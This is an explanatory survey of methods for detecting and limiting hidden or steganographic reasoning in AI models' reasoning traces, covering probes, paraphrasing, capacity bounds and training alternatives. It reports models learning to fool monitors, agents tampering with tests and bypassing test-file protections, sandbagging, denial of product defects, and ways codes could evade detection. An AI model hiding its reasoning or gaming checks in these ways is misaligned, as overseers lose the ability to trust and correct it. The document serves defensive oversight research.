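A more realistic test used a version of GPT-4.1 trained to reason in a cipher while writing programs with a backdoor that opens only for a secret input. The readers had to find the secret input from the trace. The gap grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. It was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5, so the strongest available model is not always the best sentinel. Models from the same family may share habits that help them decode each other.

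This approach needs no sample of traces known to be free of hidden codes, and it can reveal a code that is statistically identical to normal text. The size of the gap depends on how useful the hidden information is, so a single decisive bit can produce a large gap, and a message that affects nothing produces none, however long it is.

But detection depends on the overseer asking the right question. Rot13 doesn't change numerals, so when asked for the answer to a math problem, the sentinel did about as well as the writer. When they were asked whether the trace mentioned being under evaluation, the same cipher produced a large gap between them. In the loan experiment, the summary helped both the model and the sentinel predict the loan decision, but it helped neither of them name the applicant's nationality.

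A gap can also appear without a code if the sentinel is less capable. Anwar and colleagues suggest trying several sentinels, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is better evidence of a code. A weak sentinel can also make the gap too small. A 3-billion-parameter model gained more from plain traces than the 14-billion-parameter model that wrote them, because it had more room to improve, and the gap was negative.

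A model that knew about the test could do badly on purpose to make its own benefit look smaller. To do this convincingly, it would have to match the sentinel's performance, which is difficult if the overseer keeps the sentinel's identity secret. The method also misses delayed effects, because the gap will be zero if an agent stores information in its trace and acts on it long after the test ends.

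A clean test result early in training doesn't rule out a hidden code later. Anwar and colleagues found no gap in their loan experiment, but they point out that the model in an earlier experiment on the same task also began with a tone that any reader could pick up. After much more reinforcement learning, that model switched to a private scheme that the base model couldn't read as well.

Overseers can also use the gap to make a trace readable. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to paraphrase coded coin traces, rewarding it for shrinking the gap and penalizing it if the writer's answer changed. The paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap by making the traces more useful to the sentinel. A paraphraser trained without the gap in its reward did not do this.

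### Comparing traces with innocent text

Steganography researchers traditionally look for statistical differences between suspicious messages and innocent ones. Suppose the coding agent uses "check" and "verify" interchangeably, and its innocent traces use "check" 80% of the time. A simple code that sends one bit with each choice would use the two words about equally often. In 100 choices, "check" would then appear about 50 times instead of 80. Chance variation is about 4 uses, so the difference would be obvious.

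The calculation depends entirely on the 80%. To measure it, the overseer needs traces that are known to be innocent, but identifying those requires the test that the overseer is trying to build. Traces from another model are a poor substitute because models reason so differently. Traces from the same model before training are not much better. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) points out that fine-tuning normally shifts the distribution of a model's text, so a shift doesn't prove that the model is using a code.

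An agent could also avoid the difference by arranging its hidden bits so that "check" still appeared 80% of the time, and in the usual places. Researchers have built schemes that hide messages in a language model's output without changing its distribution, so no test based on that distribution can detect them. However, nobody has shown that a trace penalty would lead a model to develop such a refined code. Statistical tests also take little compute, and Anwar and colleagues suggest using them as a first screen before a test that takes more, such as the usefulness gap.

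### Looking inside the network

While a model writes, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers for every token. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results, so it doesn't need the model to put its plan into words. Researchers choose the weights using labeled examples, such as honest and cheating attempts, and then test whether the total predicts cheating in new attempts.

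*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* used probes of this kind to read the models' internal states at the tokens of the reasoning trace. Their recall stayed high even after the models had learned to fool the monitor. When the models cheated, their internal states during the reasoning were also less closely related to those during the answer. This is consistent with a model writing a harmless account and then doing something else.

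High recall doesn't show how often the probes flagged honest attempts, since a probe that flagged everything would have perfect recall. These models also had only a few ways to cheat, and the researchers could label the attempts. An overseer looking for an unknown kind of misbehavior has no such labels.

Probes may also fail outside the setting where researchers trained them. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Lip, 2026) found that probes for deliberate underperformance flagged 99% of examples from harmlessly fine-tuned models and worked on only one of five new training runs.

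Other researchers have trained probes to detect hidden messages rather than cheating. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) describes models that learned to hide 32 bits in their text. The researchers stopped the first stage of training once a model conveyed all 32 bits correctly in more than half of its attempts on new prompts. Average scores on ordinary benchmarks fell by 0.8% to 6.4%, so those benchmarks would hardly have revealed the change. But at least one of two kinds of probe detected every model from this stage.

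They set the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate. This may be acceptable for auditing a few models, but a probe with the same rate would flag 5,000 of every 100,000 traces that contain no hidden channel.

*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* compares each fine-tuned model with its base model, because any model that has read a secret may represent it somewhere, even if it doesn't pass the secret on. Probes on the later layers identified the secret with up to 33% higher accuracy in the fine-tuned models, even when the hidden message was hard to recover from the text.

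Both papers studied messaging rather than reasoning traces. A probe for steganographic reasoning would need examples of it, and so far these exist only for artificial tasks. Training a model against a probe would also make the probe less reliable, as happened to the adversary in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment with tweets.

### Learning speed as evidence of a hidden skill

An overseer can also test whether a model is capable of steganographic reasoning. Prompting the model to try shows this only if it cooperates, and Claude models often refused. OpenAI's CoT-Control also relies on instructions, so it has a similar limitation.

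In *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (December 4, 2026), Shiromani and three colleagues considered using training to detect whether a model can reason inside innocent-looking text. The method relies on transfer learning, in which skill at one task makes a related task easier to learn. A model that can already reason this way should need less training on tasks that use the same skill, even if it would refuse or pretend to fail when asked to do so.

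Research on other abilities supports this reasoning. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) measured how quickly language models learned to match medical terms with their identification codes. The speed depended strongly on what a model had already partly learned, including pairs it could not reliably produce. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses learning speed to look for unwanted behavior that a model doesn't normally show. The result depends critically on the fraction of the model's parameters that training can change. The paper also cites evidence that models regained an ability within a few steps of fine-tuning after their developers had trained it out of them.

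However, learning speed is hard to interpret without a comparison. Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned models to reason steganographically, and the models learned at very different speeds, although nobody suspected that any of them already had the skill. A fast learner might therefore just be a more capable model, or one whose design suits the task.

An earlier version of the same model is a better comparison. Suppose the earlier version, trained before developers add a trace penalty, needs 2,000 steps to learn the skill, while a copy trained with the penalty needs only 200. If the copy learns unrelated tasks no faster than the earlier version, it has probably learned something close to steganographic reasoning from training with the penalty. The overseer would also have to choose the related tasks carefully. Messaging and encoded reasoning would be poor choices because models often learn both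 without learning to combine them.

A positive result would show only that the model has the ability. The overseer would still have to examine the model's traces to find out whether it uses that ability.

### What each method can catch

Omission was the most common response to a penalty in the experiments on cheating, and it is the hardest response to detect by testing the trace. The table assumes that each method works as intended.

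| Method | Omission | Silent reasoning | Encoded reasoning | Steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the trace | No | Yes, if the model still succeeds | Shows that the trace helps, but not that it contains a code | Shows that the trace helps, but not that it contains a code |
| Altering one step | No | Suggests it, if the answer doesn't change | Yes, if the answer follows the altered symbol | Yes, but the overseer has to find the right detail to alter |
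| Paraphrasing | No | No | Yes, if the code depends on exact wording | Only if the code depends on wording or formatting |
| Usefulness gap | No | No | Yes, if the sentinel can't decode it | Yes, if the overseer asks the right question |
| Comparison with innocent text | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, with a reliable sample | Only if the code changes the statistics of the text |
| Internal probes | Yes, for kinds of cheating they have learned to recognize | Yes, for kinds of cheating they have learned to recognize | May flag the cheating without revealing the code | Untested outside artificial tasks |
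| Capability and learning-speed tests | Show whether the model can control its trace | Show how much it can do without writing | Show whether it could use a code | Show whether it could learn or already has the skill |

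## How much hidden information could a reasoning trace carry?

An overseer who can't tell whether a trace contains a code may still be able to limit how much information the code can carry. The theory of such limits grew out of the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape, and the warden lets them exchange messages only if he can read them in full. He might also forge a message to trick one of them, so the prisoners add digits to each message to prove who wrote it.

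Those extra digits can carry the escape plan without changing the visible message. Each hidden bit removes one bit of the prisoners' protection against forgery, as Simmons explains in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. With 20 bits of protection, a forger's guess succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the prisoners use 12 of those bits for their plan, a guess succeeds once in 256 attempts.

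According to *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998), the prisoners represented a problem that was still secret at the time. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. A sensor might be allowed to report the number of missiles but not their location, and the host country had to be sure the sensor sent nothing else.

A passive warden only reads the messages, while an active warden also changes them. A monitor that reads a reasoning trace is a passive warden. A paraphraser that rewords the trace before the model reads it back is an active warden.

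### Free choice sets a ceiling

A text can hide information only where its writer could have written something else. Information theory measures this freedom as entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The sum covers every option, and *p* is the probability of each. A choice between two equally likely words has an entropy of 1 bit. If the coding agent's innocent traces use "check" 80% of the time and "verify" 20% of the time, each choice between them has an entropy of 0.72 bits. A hundred such choices can therefore hide at most 72 bits without changing how often the two words appear.

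To be undetectable, coded traces must have the same probabilities as ordinary ones. They therefore have the same entropy, which limits how many hidden bits they can carry. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that a scheme can approach this limit as the text gets longer, at least when each symbol depends on only a limited number of earlier ones.

Suppose a trace has 10,000 tokens with an average of 0.5 bits of free choice in each:

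10,000 × 0.5 = 5,000 bits

That is 625 bytes, or about a hundred English words. Some models' answers have had more entropy per token than this estimate assumes. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) measured the entropy of answers from a small Llama 2 chat model. Its answers to general requests averaged 783 bits in 1,274 characters, and its answers to math questions averaged 521 bits in 807 characters. Both come to more than 600 bits per kilobyte, or roughly 2.5 bits per token at four characters per token.

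The figure for a current reasoning model could be quite different. Reinforcement learning can make a model's wording more uniform, which lowers the maximum amount of hidden information the trace can carry. Skaf and colleagues had to counteract this effect to give their coin model a chance of finding a code.

Enough entropy also doesn't guarantee a usable scheme. The 2009 paper *Using Kolmogorov Complexity for Understanding Some Limitations on Steganography* proves that some sources have almost as much entropy as random bits but are nearly useless for hiding information. A scheme that hides information in such a source undetectably and at a steady rate would have to specify a large share of the texts the source can produce, so its description would grow exponentially with the length of the text. A language model has an advantage because it calculates the probabilities of its own words.

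### What a passive warden can detect

Most codes would change the probabilities of a model's words at least slightly. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, measures the change by relative entropy:

relative entropy = Σ *P*(*t*) ln [*P*(*t*) ÷ *Q*(*t*)]

Here *P*(*t*) is the probability that an innocent model writes trace *t*, and *Q*(*t*) is the probability that a model using the code writes it. The result is zero if *P*(*t*) and *Q*(*t*) are equal for every trace. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

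A detector can raise a false alarm on an innocent trace or miss a coded one. If it ignores the trace and guesses, its two error rates add up to 1. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits how much any detector can improve on this:

false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − √(relative entropy ÷ 2)

If the relative entropy between innocent and coded traces is 0.02 nats, the square root of half that value is 0.1, so a detector's false-positive and miss rates add up to at least 0.9. A detector that flags 5% of innocent traces would miss at least 85% of coded ones, no matter how much computing power it used.

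Staying below 0.02 nats over a long trace is hard for a code because relative entropy adds up across independent choices. An agent that uses "check" and "verify" equally often, instead of 80% and 20% of the time, adds 0.19 nats with every choice. Even if it lowers "check" from 80% to 78%, the total exceeds 0.02 nats after 17 choices.

Evidence also adds up across traces. If each trace contributes 0.02 nats, 50 independent traces contribute 1 nat, and the lower limit on the sum of the two error rates falls from 0.9 to 0.29. With 100 traces, the limit is zero. An auditor might therefore find a code in a large collection of traces that no detector could reliably find in one, but would still need a reliable sample of traces without a code.

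Pinsker's inequality applies only to a warden who judges the text alone. A developer can also alter the trace, look inside the network, or measure how much the trace helps different readers.

### Proofs that some messages are undetectable

Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002) that two people can exchange hidden messages that no observer with realistic computing power can detect. Their proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on such functions. Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2016) constructed a scheme that is secure without that assumption.

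The 2002 scheme also requires the prisoners to share a secret key and the sender to be able to draw innocent text repeatedly from the same point in a conversation. The sender stops when the text fits both the secret message and the conversation. Hopper and colleagues call the source of innocent text the weakest part of their constructions, because a person can't easily produce many independent versions of the same remark. A language model can produce them much more easily.

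*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) describes every scheme with a relative entropy of exactly zero. Each one corresponds to a coupling, a way of pairing messages with texts that leaves the overall probability of every text unchanged.

For example, suppose a message is one random bit, and innocent text uses "check" 80% of the time and "verify" the other 20%. The sender always writes "check" for 0. For 1, the sender writes "check" 60% of the time and "verify" 40%. Overall, "check" still appears 80% of the time, so its frequency doesn't reveal the code. The receiver learns about 0.24 bits per word on average. Schemes can get closer to the ceiling of 0.72 bits per word by spreading a longer message over many words.

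Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also proved that the most efficient of these schemes are the couplings with the lowest total entropy. When they tested an approximate version on GPT-2, an early language model, the relative entropy was zero to within the precision of the computer's arithmetic. The method assumes a shared private key and exact knowledge of the probabilities of innocent text. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, a 2026 paper, points out that the receiver sometimes decodes bits incorrectly and that the calculation is slow for a language model's large vocabulary.

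A model that learns a code under a trace penalty would have trouble meeting the theorems' conditions. It has no exact description of the traces its monitor would accept as innocent, and it can't easily keep a key secret because the developer has a copy of its weights. Anderson and Petitcolas assume that the warden knows how the prisoners hide their messages, so only the key protects the messages. A developer has everything the model uses to read its own code and can run the model as a decoder, even without understanding the code.

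*Public Key Steganography*, a follow-up to the work of Hopper and colleagues, shows that under standard cryptographic assumptions, the two parties don't need to share a secret in advance. The receiver still needs a private key, so this doesn't solve the model's problem. The model would also have to do the cryptography inside its network while writing ordinary text. Roger and Greenblatt note that human-written schemes can use hash functions and other procedures with many sequential steps, which a model might be unable to reproduce.

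The theorems are more worrying when an attacker controls the computer that runs the model. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who takes over a server and hides stolen model weights in the model's ordinary replies. With a sophisticated scheme, the attacker can hide almost as many bits as the replies have bits of entropy.

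Their defense takes away the attacker's freedom to choose words. A model picks its words using pseudorandom numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A trusted computer that knows the seed can rerun the model and check whether it picks the same words, allowing for small differences between machines. For one model with 30 billion parameters, this reduced the capacity of the hidden channel to less than 0.5% of its original level. In their example, stealing a model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

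Rinberg and colleagues say their method doesn't cover information that the model reveals as part of its intended behavior. A code learned in training would be in the weights, so rerunning the model would produce the same coded trace, and the trace would pass the check.

### Paraphrasing as an active warden

An active warden can destroy a hidden message without finding it. Anderson and Petitcolas describe postal censors, in wartime and at other times, who moved the hands of watches in shipments and rephrased telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", which prompted the reply "is father dead or deceased?"

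Hopper and colleagues point out that a warden with unlimited power could destroy any hidden information by replacing every message with a fresh innocent one. They also proved that prisoners can still communicate secretly if the warden can make only limited changes. A paraphraser is limited in this way because it must preserve the reasoning the model needs.

Roger and Greenblatt measured how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. They built an encoder that answered a question while hiding a random message in the answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo then reworded the answer, and a decoder that knew the code tried to recover the message. They designed the codes themselves, mostly using the stronger GPT-4, aiming for codes at least as good as any that a model of the time would learn.

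The most effective paraphraser could see the question and kept only what was relevant to answering it. It almost always reduced the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer. The paper's headline figure is 3 bits per kilobyte, which is about right for the shortest answers:

2 bits ÷ 0.75 kilobytes ≈ 2.7 bits per kilobyte

For answers of 1.3 kilobytes, the same limit would be about 1.5 bits per kilobyte.

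The headline figure also assumes that training penalizes odd-looking text. Some codes hid the message in an invented acronym, which a paraphraser might keep because it could be real. The penalty rules out the most blatant of these codes. But when the encoder checked its own answers and replaced any that looked suspicious, it still got an average of 2 bits through.

A code with a low average capacity can still occasionally transmit a complete message. Suppose a 30-bit message arrives intact in one of every fifteen answers and is useless in the rest. Roger and Greenblatt's formula gives this code a capacity of less than 2 bits per answer.

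Three bits per kilobyte is only about 0.5% of the entropy measured in Llama 2's answers. However, the codes created by prompting were meant to hide only 4 to 30 bits per answer, far below the ceiling. The result therefore shows that paraphrasing defeats several simple codes, but doesn't establish a mathematical limit on all codes.

Paraphrasing hardly affected the quality of math answers, but a judge preferred the answers to general requests 8% less often after paraphrasing. Roger and Greenblatt expected paraphrasing to work less well when the paraphraser is much weaker than the model it rewords. In a program, for example, two function calls might work equally well in either order, so their order could carry a hidden bit. A weak paraphraser might be unable to determine whether swapping them is safe.

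### Later tests of rewriting

Paraphrasing is less effective against a code that doesn't depend on particular words. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) had models hide messages of about 4 to 6 bits in the kinds of reasoning steps a trace contained. After ordinary paraphrasing, the receiver still recovered between 30% and 99% of the messages in full, depending on the model and the task. When the paraphraser was told which feature to remove, recovery fell by 58 to 72 percentage points in the cases tested.

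In the best case, more than 4 bits per trace survived ordinary paraphrasing, over twice Roger and Greenblatt's limit for an answer. However, Zhou and May gave the code to both the sender and the receiver, and didn't test whether a monitor would notice it. Their models also encoded random bits by rewriting finished traces, so the hidden information wasn't used to solve the problems.

Developers who paraphrase only suspicious traces to save money may let hidden messages through. *StegoGuard-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) tested 104 messages hidden in the choice of synonyms. Rewriting every response stopped the receiver from fully recovering 103 of them. Rewriting only the responses flagged by a detector, which was set to avoid false alarms, stopped just one. A more sensitive setting gave better protection but also changed 35 of 104 responses with no hidden message.

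Paraphrasing a finished trace does not stop a model from using a code while it reasons, because the model reads each word of its trace as soon as it has written it. To disrupt such a code, the developer has to interrupt the model, reword what it has written so far, and have it continue from the new version. Roger and Greenblatt suggest doing this at several points in a long trace.

If the developer rewords the trace after every kilobyte, the 3-bit limit applies to what the model can pass from one kilobyte to the next. Within each kilobyte, the model can still use its original wording, which could carry up to about 600 bits at the entropy of Llama 2's answers.

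### When a few bits are enough

A reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes. At 3 bits per kilobyte, it could still carry

40 × 3 = 120 bits

This is only 2.4% of the 5,000 bits in the earlier example, but it is almost enough for two 64-bit encryption keys and far more than the single bit an agent needs to remember whether to tamper with its tests.

Roger and Greenblatt showed how useful a very small message can be. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a political question and a short biography of the user, and trained it to give the answer the user would agree with. The biography gave the user's year of birth and said whether the user had liked the president elected when they were a certain age. To infer the user's politics, the model had to work out the year of the election and remember who won.

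When the model had to answer at once, it matched the user's politics 54% of the time. The researchers then trained it to begin with one of 18 bland sentences, each of which stood for an election year, and the figure rose to 80%. Choosing among 18 sentences conveys about 4.2 bits. Random opening sentences didn't help, so the model was using the hidden year and not just the extra text. In two of the six training runs, the model failed to learn the code reliably, even though the researchers had supplied it.

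Paraphrasing would probably have defeated this code. A similar code with 16 opening sentences carried at most 1 bit per answer after the best paraphraser rewrote the text. But the experiment shows that limiting hidden information to a few bits doesn't rule out a useful hidden step.

Some longer calculations also need very little memory. A model tracking a coin through 24 flips has to record only one bit per flip, heads or tails. GPT-5.5 hid this calculation in its packing task. The 24 bits would fit in 8 kilobytes of text at Roger and Greenblatt's rate.

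Paraphrasing does make such a calculation less reliable, because each step depends on the one before. Suppose the model reads the coin's side back from a hidden note after every flip, and the paraphraser reverses each note 10% of the time. The final answer is right only if the number of reversals is even:

chance of a correct answer = (1 + 0.8²⁴) ÷ 2 ≈ 50%

The model might as well guess, even though each individual note is 90% reliable. It could compensate by writing several copies of each note and going with the majority:

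| Copies of each note | Notes in total | Chance that the majority is wrong | Chance of a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 72 | 2.8% | 63% |
| 5 | 120 | 0.9% | 83% |
| 9 | 216 | 0.09% | 98% |

A note that is wrong 10% of the time can carry at most 0.53 bits reliably, so 216 notes use about 115 bits of capacity. The 40-kilobyte trace has just enough room for them. The model would also have to count the copies while tracking the coin and writing innocent-looking text. In experiments by Schulz and colleagues, most models couldn't combine hidden notes with even a simple calculation.

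### What a limit on bits can rule out

A model can do some difficult calculations with a small memory if it can update that memory many times. In the shell game, it needs only 2.3 bits at any moment to remember which of five cups hides the ball. Yet Schulz and colleagues point out that the game is complete for a class of problems called NC¹. This means that every problem in the class, including working out whether a logical formula is true, can be rewritten as a shell game, though possibly a very long one.

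A limit on hidden bits therefore restricts the length of a calculation more than its difficulty. If the model must record the ball's position after every move, 120 bits are enough for 51 moves. A game of 1,000 moves would need a trace of about 770 kilobytes. A model that could work out four moves internally before each note would need a quarter as much text.

The limit is most useful against plans that require a lot of stored information. For example, an agent secretly collecting software flaws over many sessions would have to fit its descriptions of them into a few hundred bits. A developer could estimate a safe limit by training models to do a dangerous task while passing along as few bits as possible. This would show how little information those models need, but a better model might need less.

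The limit doesn't apply to silent reasoning, which doesn't use the trace to carry information. For example, a transformer can often track the coin without notes. Paraphrasing can disrupt the model's notes, and if the model restarts from the reworded text, it also loses the internal results it stored while writing the original. But it can still work out the answer again from the problem in its prompt. GPT-6 Astra can apparently do work that would take a student 40 minutes without writing anything, and this would require no hidden bits.

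## What can developers do instead of penalizing the trace?

Developers usually penalize the trace to get something else, such as text fit to show users or an agent that cheats less. They can often get the same result without scoring the trace, though always with some drawback.

### Summaries for users

If developers are worried that users will see unsuitable content in the trace, they can leave the trace alone and change what users see. OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarize the trace or remove whatever violates content policies. A monitor can still read the original. For example, Baker and colleagues point out that a model deciding whether to refuse a question about a dangerous chemical may write down some of the chemistry first. The summary can omit the chemistry without the model learning to keep it out of its reasoning.

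A summary can also keep personal details off the user's screen, but the raw trace still contains them, so the developer has to restrict who can read it. The developer also has to stop planted instructions from getting the model to repeat its reasoning in its answer. Users can't check the reasoning themselves, and the summarizer uses extra computing power. A company that publishes its model's weights can't limit users to a summary, because anyone who runs the model can read its traces.

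Korbak and colleagues explain that some pressure can still reach the trace through people's preferences. Suppose people who rate a coding agent's work can see its traces, and they mark down one attempt because the agent considered skipping the tests, even though its final code is fine. The developer then trains a preference model on the ratings and uses its scores to train the agent. The preference model is given only final answers, but its scores partly reflect what people disliked in the traces.

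A summary weakens this effect but may not remove it, since people can dislike a summary too. Collecting ratings from people who see only the answer would be safer. Even then, spillover from training on answers can change the trace. Separate networks for the trace and the answer might reduce spillover. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports two remedies that gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

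### Repairing the task

Developers can reduce cheating most directly by fixing the task so that cheating no longer earns the reward. They can use a monitor to find the loopholes without including its output in the reward, as OpenAI did in its large training run.

Repairs take work and can leave gaps. OpenAI's standard precaution was to stop the agent from editing test files. In some attempts, the agent got around this by changing a library that the tests relied on. In others, its code read the test files as it ran and extracted the expected values. Some tasks, such as translating theorems into Lean, also have no reliable checker to repair.

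Developers can also fix the loopholes that a monitor finds in the traces. Suppose a set of coding tasks has twenty loopholes, and the agent discusses fifteen of them openly in its traces but exploits the other five without mentioning them. The monitor reports the fifteen and the developer closes them, so the only cheating left is the kind the monitor misses, and further training reinforces it. Baker and colleagues describe this as a very slight evolutionary pressure on the trace, and Korbak and colleagues note that it could act across several training runs. Baker and colleagues had found no evidence of this pressure when they published their experiments.

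This pressure should be much weaker than the pressure from a penalty. A penalty lowers the reward for any attempt whose trace mentions cheating, whereas a repair stops a trick from working whether or not the agent mentions it. Developers can weaken the pressure further by looking for cheats in ways that don't depend on the trace, such as running extra tests the agent never sees or inspecting a random sample of the attempts the monitor cleared.

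Developers can also use a monitor to decide which model to keep. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a thought experiment by Matt MacDermott that shows how this differs from a penalty. Suppose nine out of ten training methods produce a misaligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but training can easily teach a model to fool it. If the developer adds the test to the reward, practically every model learns to pass, so a model that passes still has only a 10% chance of being aligned. If the developer keeps the test out of training and discards every model that fails, the chance is

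(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

The developer would have to discard 82% of the models, which is expensive if each one takes a full training run. The calculation also assumes that the developer tries a fresh method each time. A developer who keeps adjusting one method until its model passes is gradually optimizing against the test.

### Rewarding traces that predict the output

A developer can reward the model for traces that reveal what it is about to do, instead of discouraging certain words. Mutual information measures how much the traces reveal. Suppose the coding agent repairs the code half the time and tampers with the tests the other half. Before reading the trace, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about which it will do. If the trace always reveals which, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the observer can use the trace to predict correctly 90% of the time, it is about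 0.53 bits, and if the trace contains nothing relevant, it is zero.

Anwar and colleagues turned their estimate of this measure into a reward for each attempt:

reward = log(probability after its own trace ÷ average probability after all the traces) ÷ length of the output

Suppose one of four attempts tampers with the tests. The model would make that edit with a probability of 0.8 after the trace from that attempt, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the traces from the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 1.4 bits, before dividing by the length. If the trace had left out the plan, the reward could have been zero. Nobody has to label tampering as bad. The calculation also doesn't use a monitor, so the reward doesn't teach the model what a monitor would miss.

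Anwar and colleagues added it to the training that had taught their models to fool a monitor. The Python model stopped cheating during training, and the math model never started cheating. The Lean model still cheated, but much less. The traces also became more complete, with average scores rising from 1.7 to 2.6 out of 4 on the Python problems and from 1.0 to 2.5 on the Lean task.

The researchers compared this with directly rewarding traces that led the monitor to the right verdict, which requires knowing the right verdict for every attempt. On the Python and math problems, the monitor ended up about equally accurate with either reward.

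### Repairing damaged traces

In October 2026, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used mutual information to repair models whose traces had already become less informative. It changed the method to give equal rewards to the most informative quarter of the traces, so that training focuses on the rest. It also added a term that penalizes the model if its outputs after a trace differ too much from those it would have produced before the repair.

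One of the damaged models had learned to fool a monitor on Python problems, and another had learned from made-up documents to hide product defects from customers.

| Model | Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Attempts that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Python | Attempts that solve the problem | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Python | Cheats the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Python | Other attempts the monitor flags | 2.9% | 3.9% |
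| Customer support | Attempts that deny a real defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer support | Denials the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The monitor still misses most of the Python model's cheats after the repair. But undetected cheats fell from about 85% to about 17% of all attempts, mainly because the model cheats less often.

Without the second term, the Python model cheated even less, in 10.7% of attempts, and the monitor caught more than half of those cheats. But the monitor also flagged 20.1% of the other attempts, and the model solved only 20.7% of the problems. The customer-support model did best without the second term and stopped denying defects altogether.

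To find out why the Python model improved, the researchers gave the damaged model traces written by its repaired versions. It solved 48% of the problems with these traces and 12% with its own. The repair had mainly moved the model toward reasoning from which it could already have written correct code. That was a good result here, but it means developers can't count on the method to change only the trace.

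A third model, gpt-oss-120B, became harder to monitor because the researchers trained it to keep its reasoning short. On science questions, the repair recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition math, it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability and kept 73% of the savings.

Informative traces tend to take more computation to generate. When the researchers applied the method to an undamaged model, its traces on ethical questions roughly doubled in length. Calculating the reward also takes extra computation, because eight attempts at a problem give 64 combinations of trace and output to score.

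### Could a private code earn the reward?

The reward depends on the model's own probabilities, so a code the model understands can score as high as plain English, as Anwar and colleagues acknowledge. In their equation task, a working code would have received every part of the reward, and the one run that produced unreadable traces had by far the highest mutual information.

The second term in *Monitorability Is Trainable* discourages a model from inventing a code during the repair. Suppose a model normally fixes the program after writing "review the specification". To make this phrase a signal for tampering, the model would have to start tampering after writing it, and the term penalizes that change.

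However, the term preserves whatever meanings the model's words have when the repair begins. If an earlier trace penalty had taught the model a code, the repair could preserve that code and reward the model for using it. The experiments don't test this, because the damaged models had mostly learned to leave information out.

Developers could calculate the probabilities with another model, such as the monitor, which couldn't benefit from a code it can't read. Anwar and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. They expect it would make the reward harder to estimate and optimize.

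A model might also try to raise its reward by copying its answer into the trace. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120B with the reward and, in some runs, told it how the scoring worked. The share of traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 26% when the researchers described the scoring in full, and to 55% when they only hinted at it. But only about 1% of traces showed a deliberate attempt to game the score, and they saw no meaningful effect on mutual information. Copying an answer earns no reward if the model would have given the same answer after any of its other traces.

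Developers can also get more information without any training by questioning the model afterward. OpenAI kept the original reasoning in the conversation and asked questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This generally improved monitoring, though less so when the monitor saw the model's reply without its new reasoning. The results are preliminary, but the method requires no extra work until somebody has a reason to look more closely.

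### Checking that nothing grades the trace

These alternatives replace deliberate penalties, so they don't prevent developers from grading the trace by accident. The simplest precaution is to remove the trace before the reward code runs, then test automatically that none of it reached that code. These tests need to run continuously, because OpenAI and Anthropic both found their errors late. Redwood Research thinks the smaller error in Opus 4.6 should have prompted Anthropic to rework its process.

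Automatic tests cost little compared with a training run, but they won't catch spillover or imitation of older models. Redwood Research also expects companies to have AI models do more of their AI development. Those models learn in training to do well on whatever is likely to be checked, so they may miss mistakes of this kind.

### The monitorability tax

Baker and colleagues use the term "monitorability tax" for what developers give up to keep traces useful for monitoring. Developers might have to deploy a slightly less capable model or spend more on running it. They also give up any early gains from penalizing the trace.

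OpenAI later measured one form of this tax. It trained a family of models, the largest with about a hundred times as much pretraining compute as the smallest, and varied how long each model reasoned. In general, a small model that reasoned for longer could match the performance of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it used more compute. If the larger model had used that much compute to reason for longer, it would have performed slightly better than the small one but been harder to monitor.

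OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. It also didn't count the time users would spend waiting for longer reasoning.

### The dispute over training on traces

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi takes the strictest view, arguing that developers should train only on a model's final output. If they train on the tool they use to inspect its reasoning, they teach the model to defeat that tool.

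OpenAI's advice is less absolute. The company strongly recommends against heavy pressure on the traces of leading models, and urges extreme caution even with light pressure because developers would have trouble telling when a model had started to hide its intent. Korbak and colleagues recommend measuring monitorability and considering it in training and deployment decisions. If it falls during training, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers not to train traces to "look nice", all else being equal.

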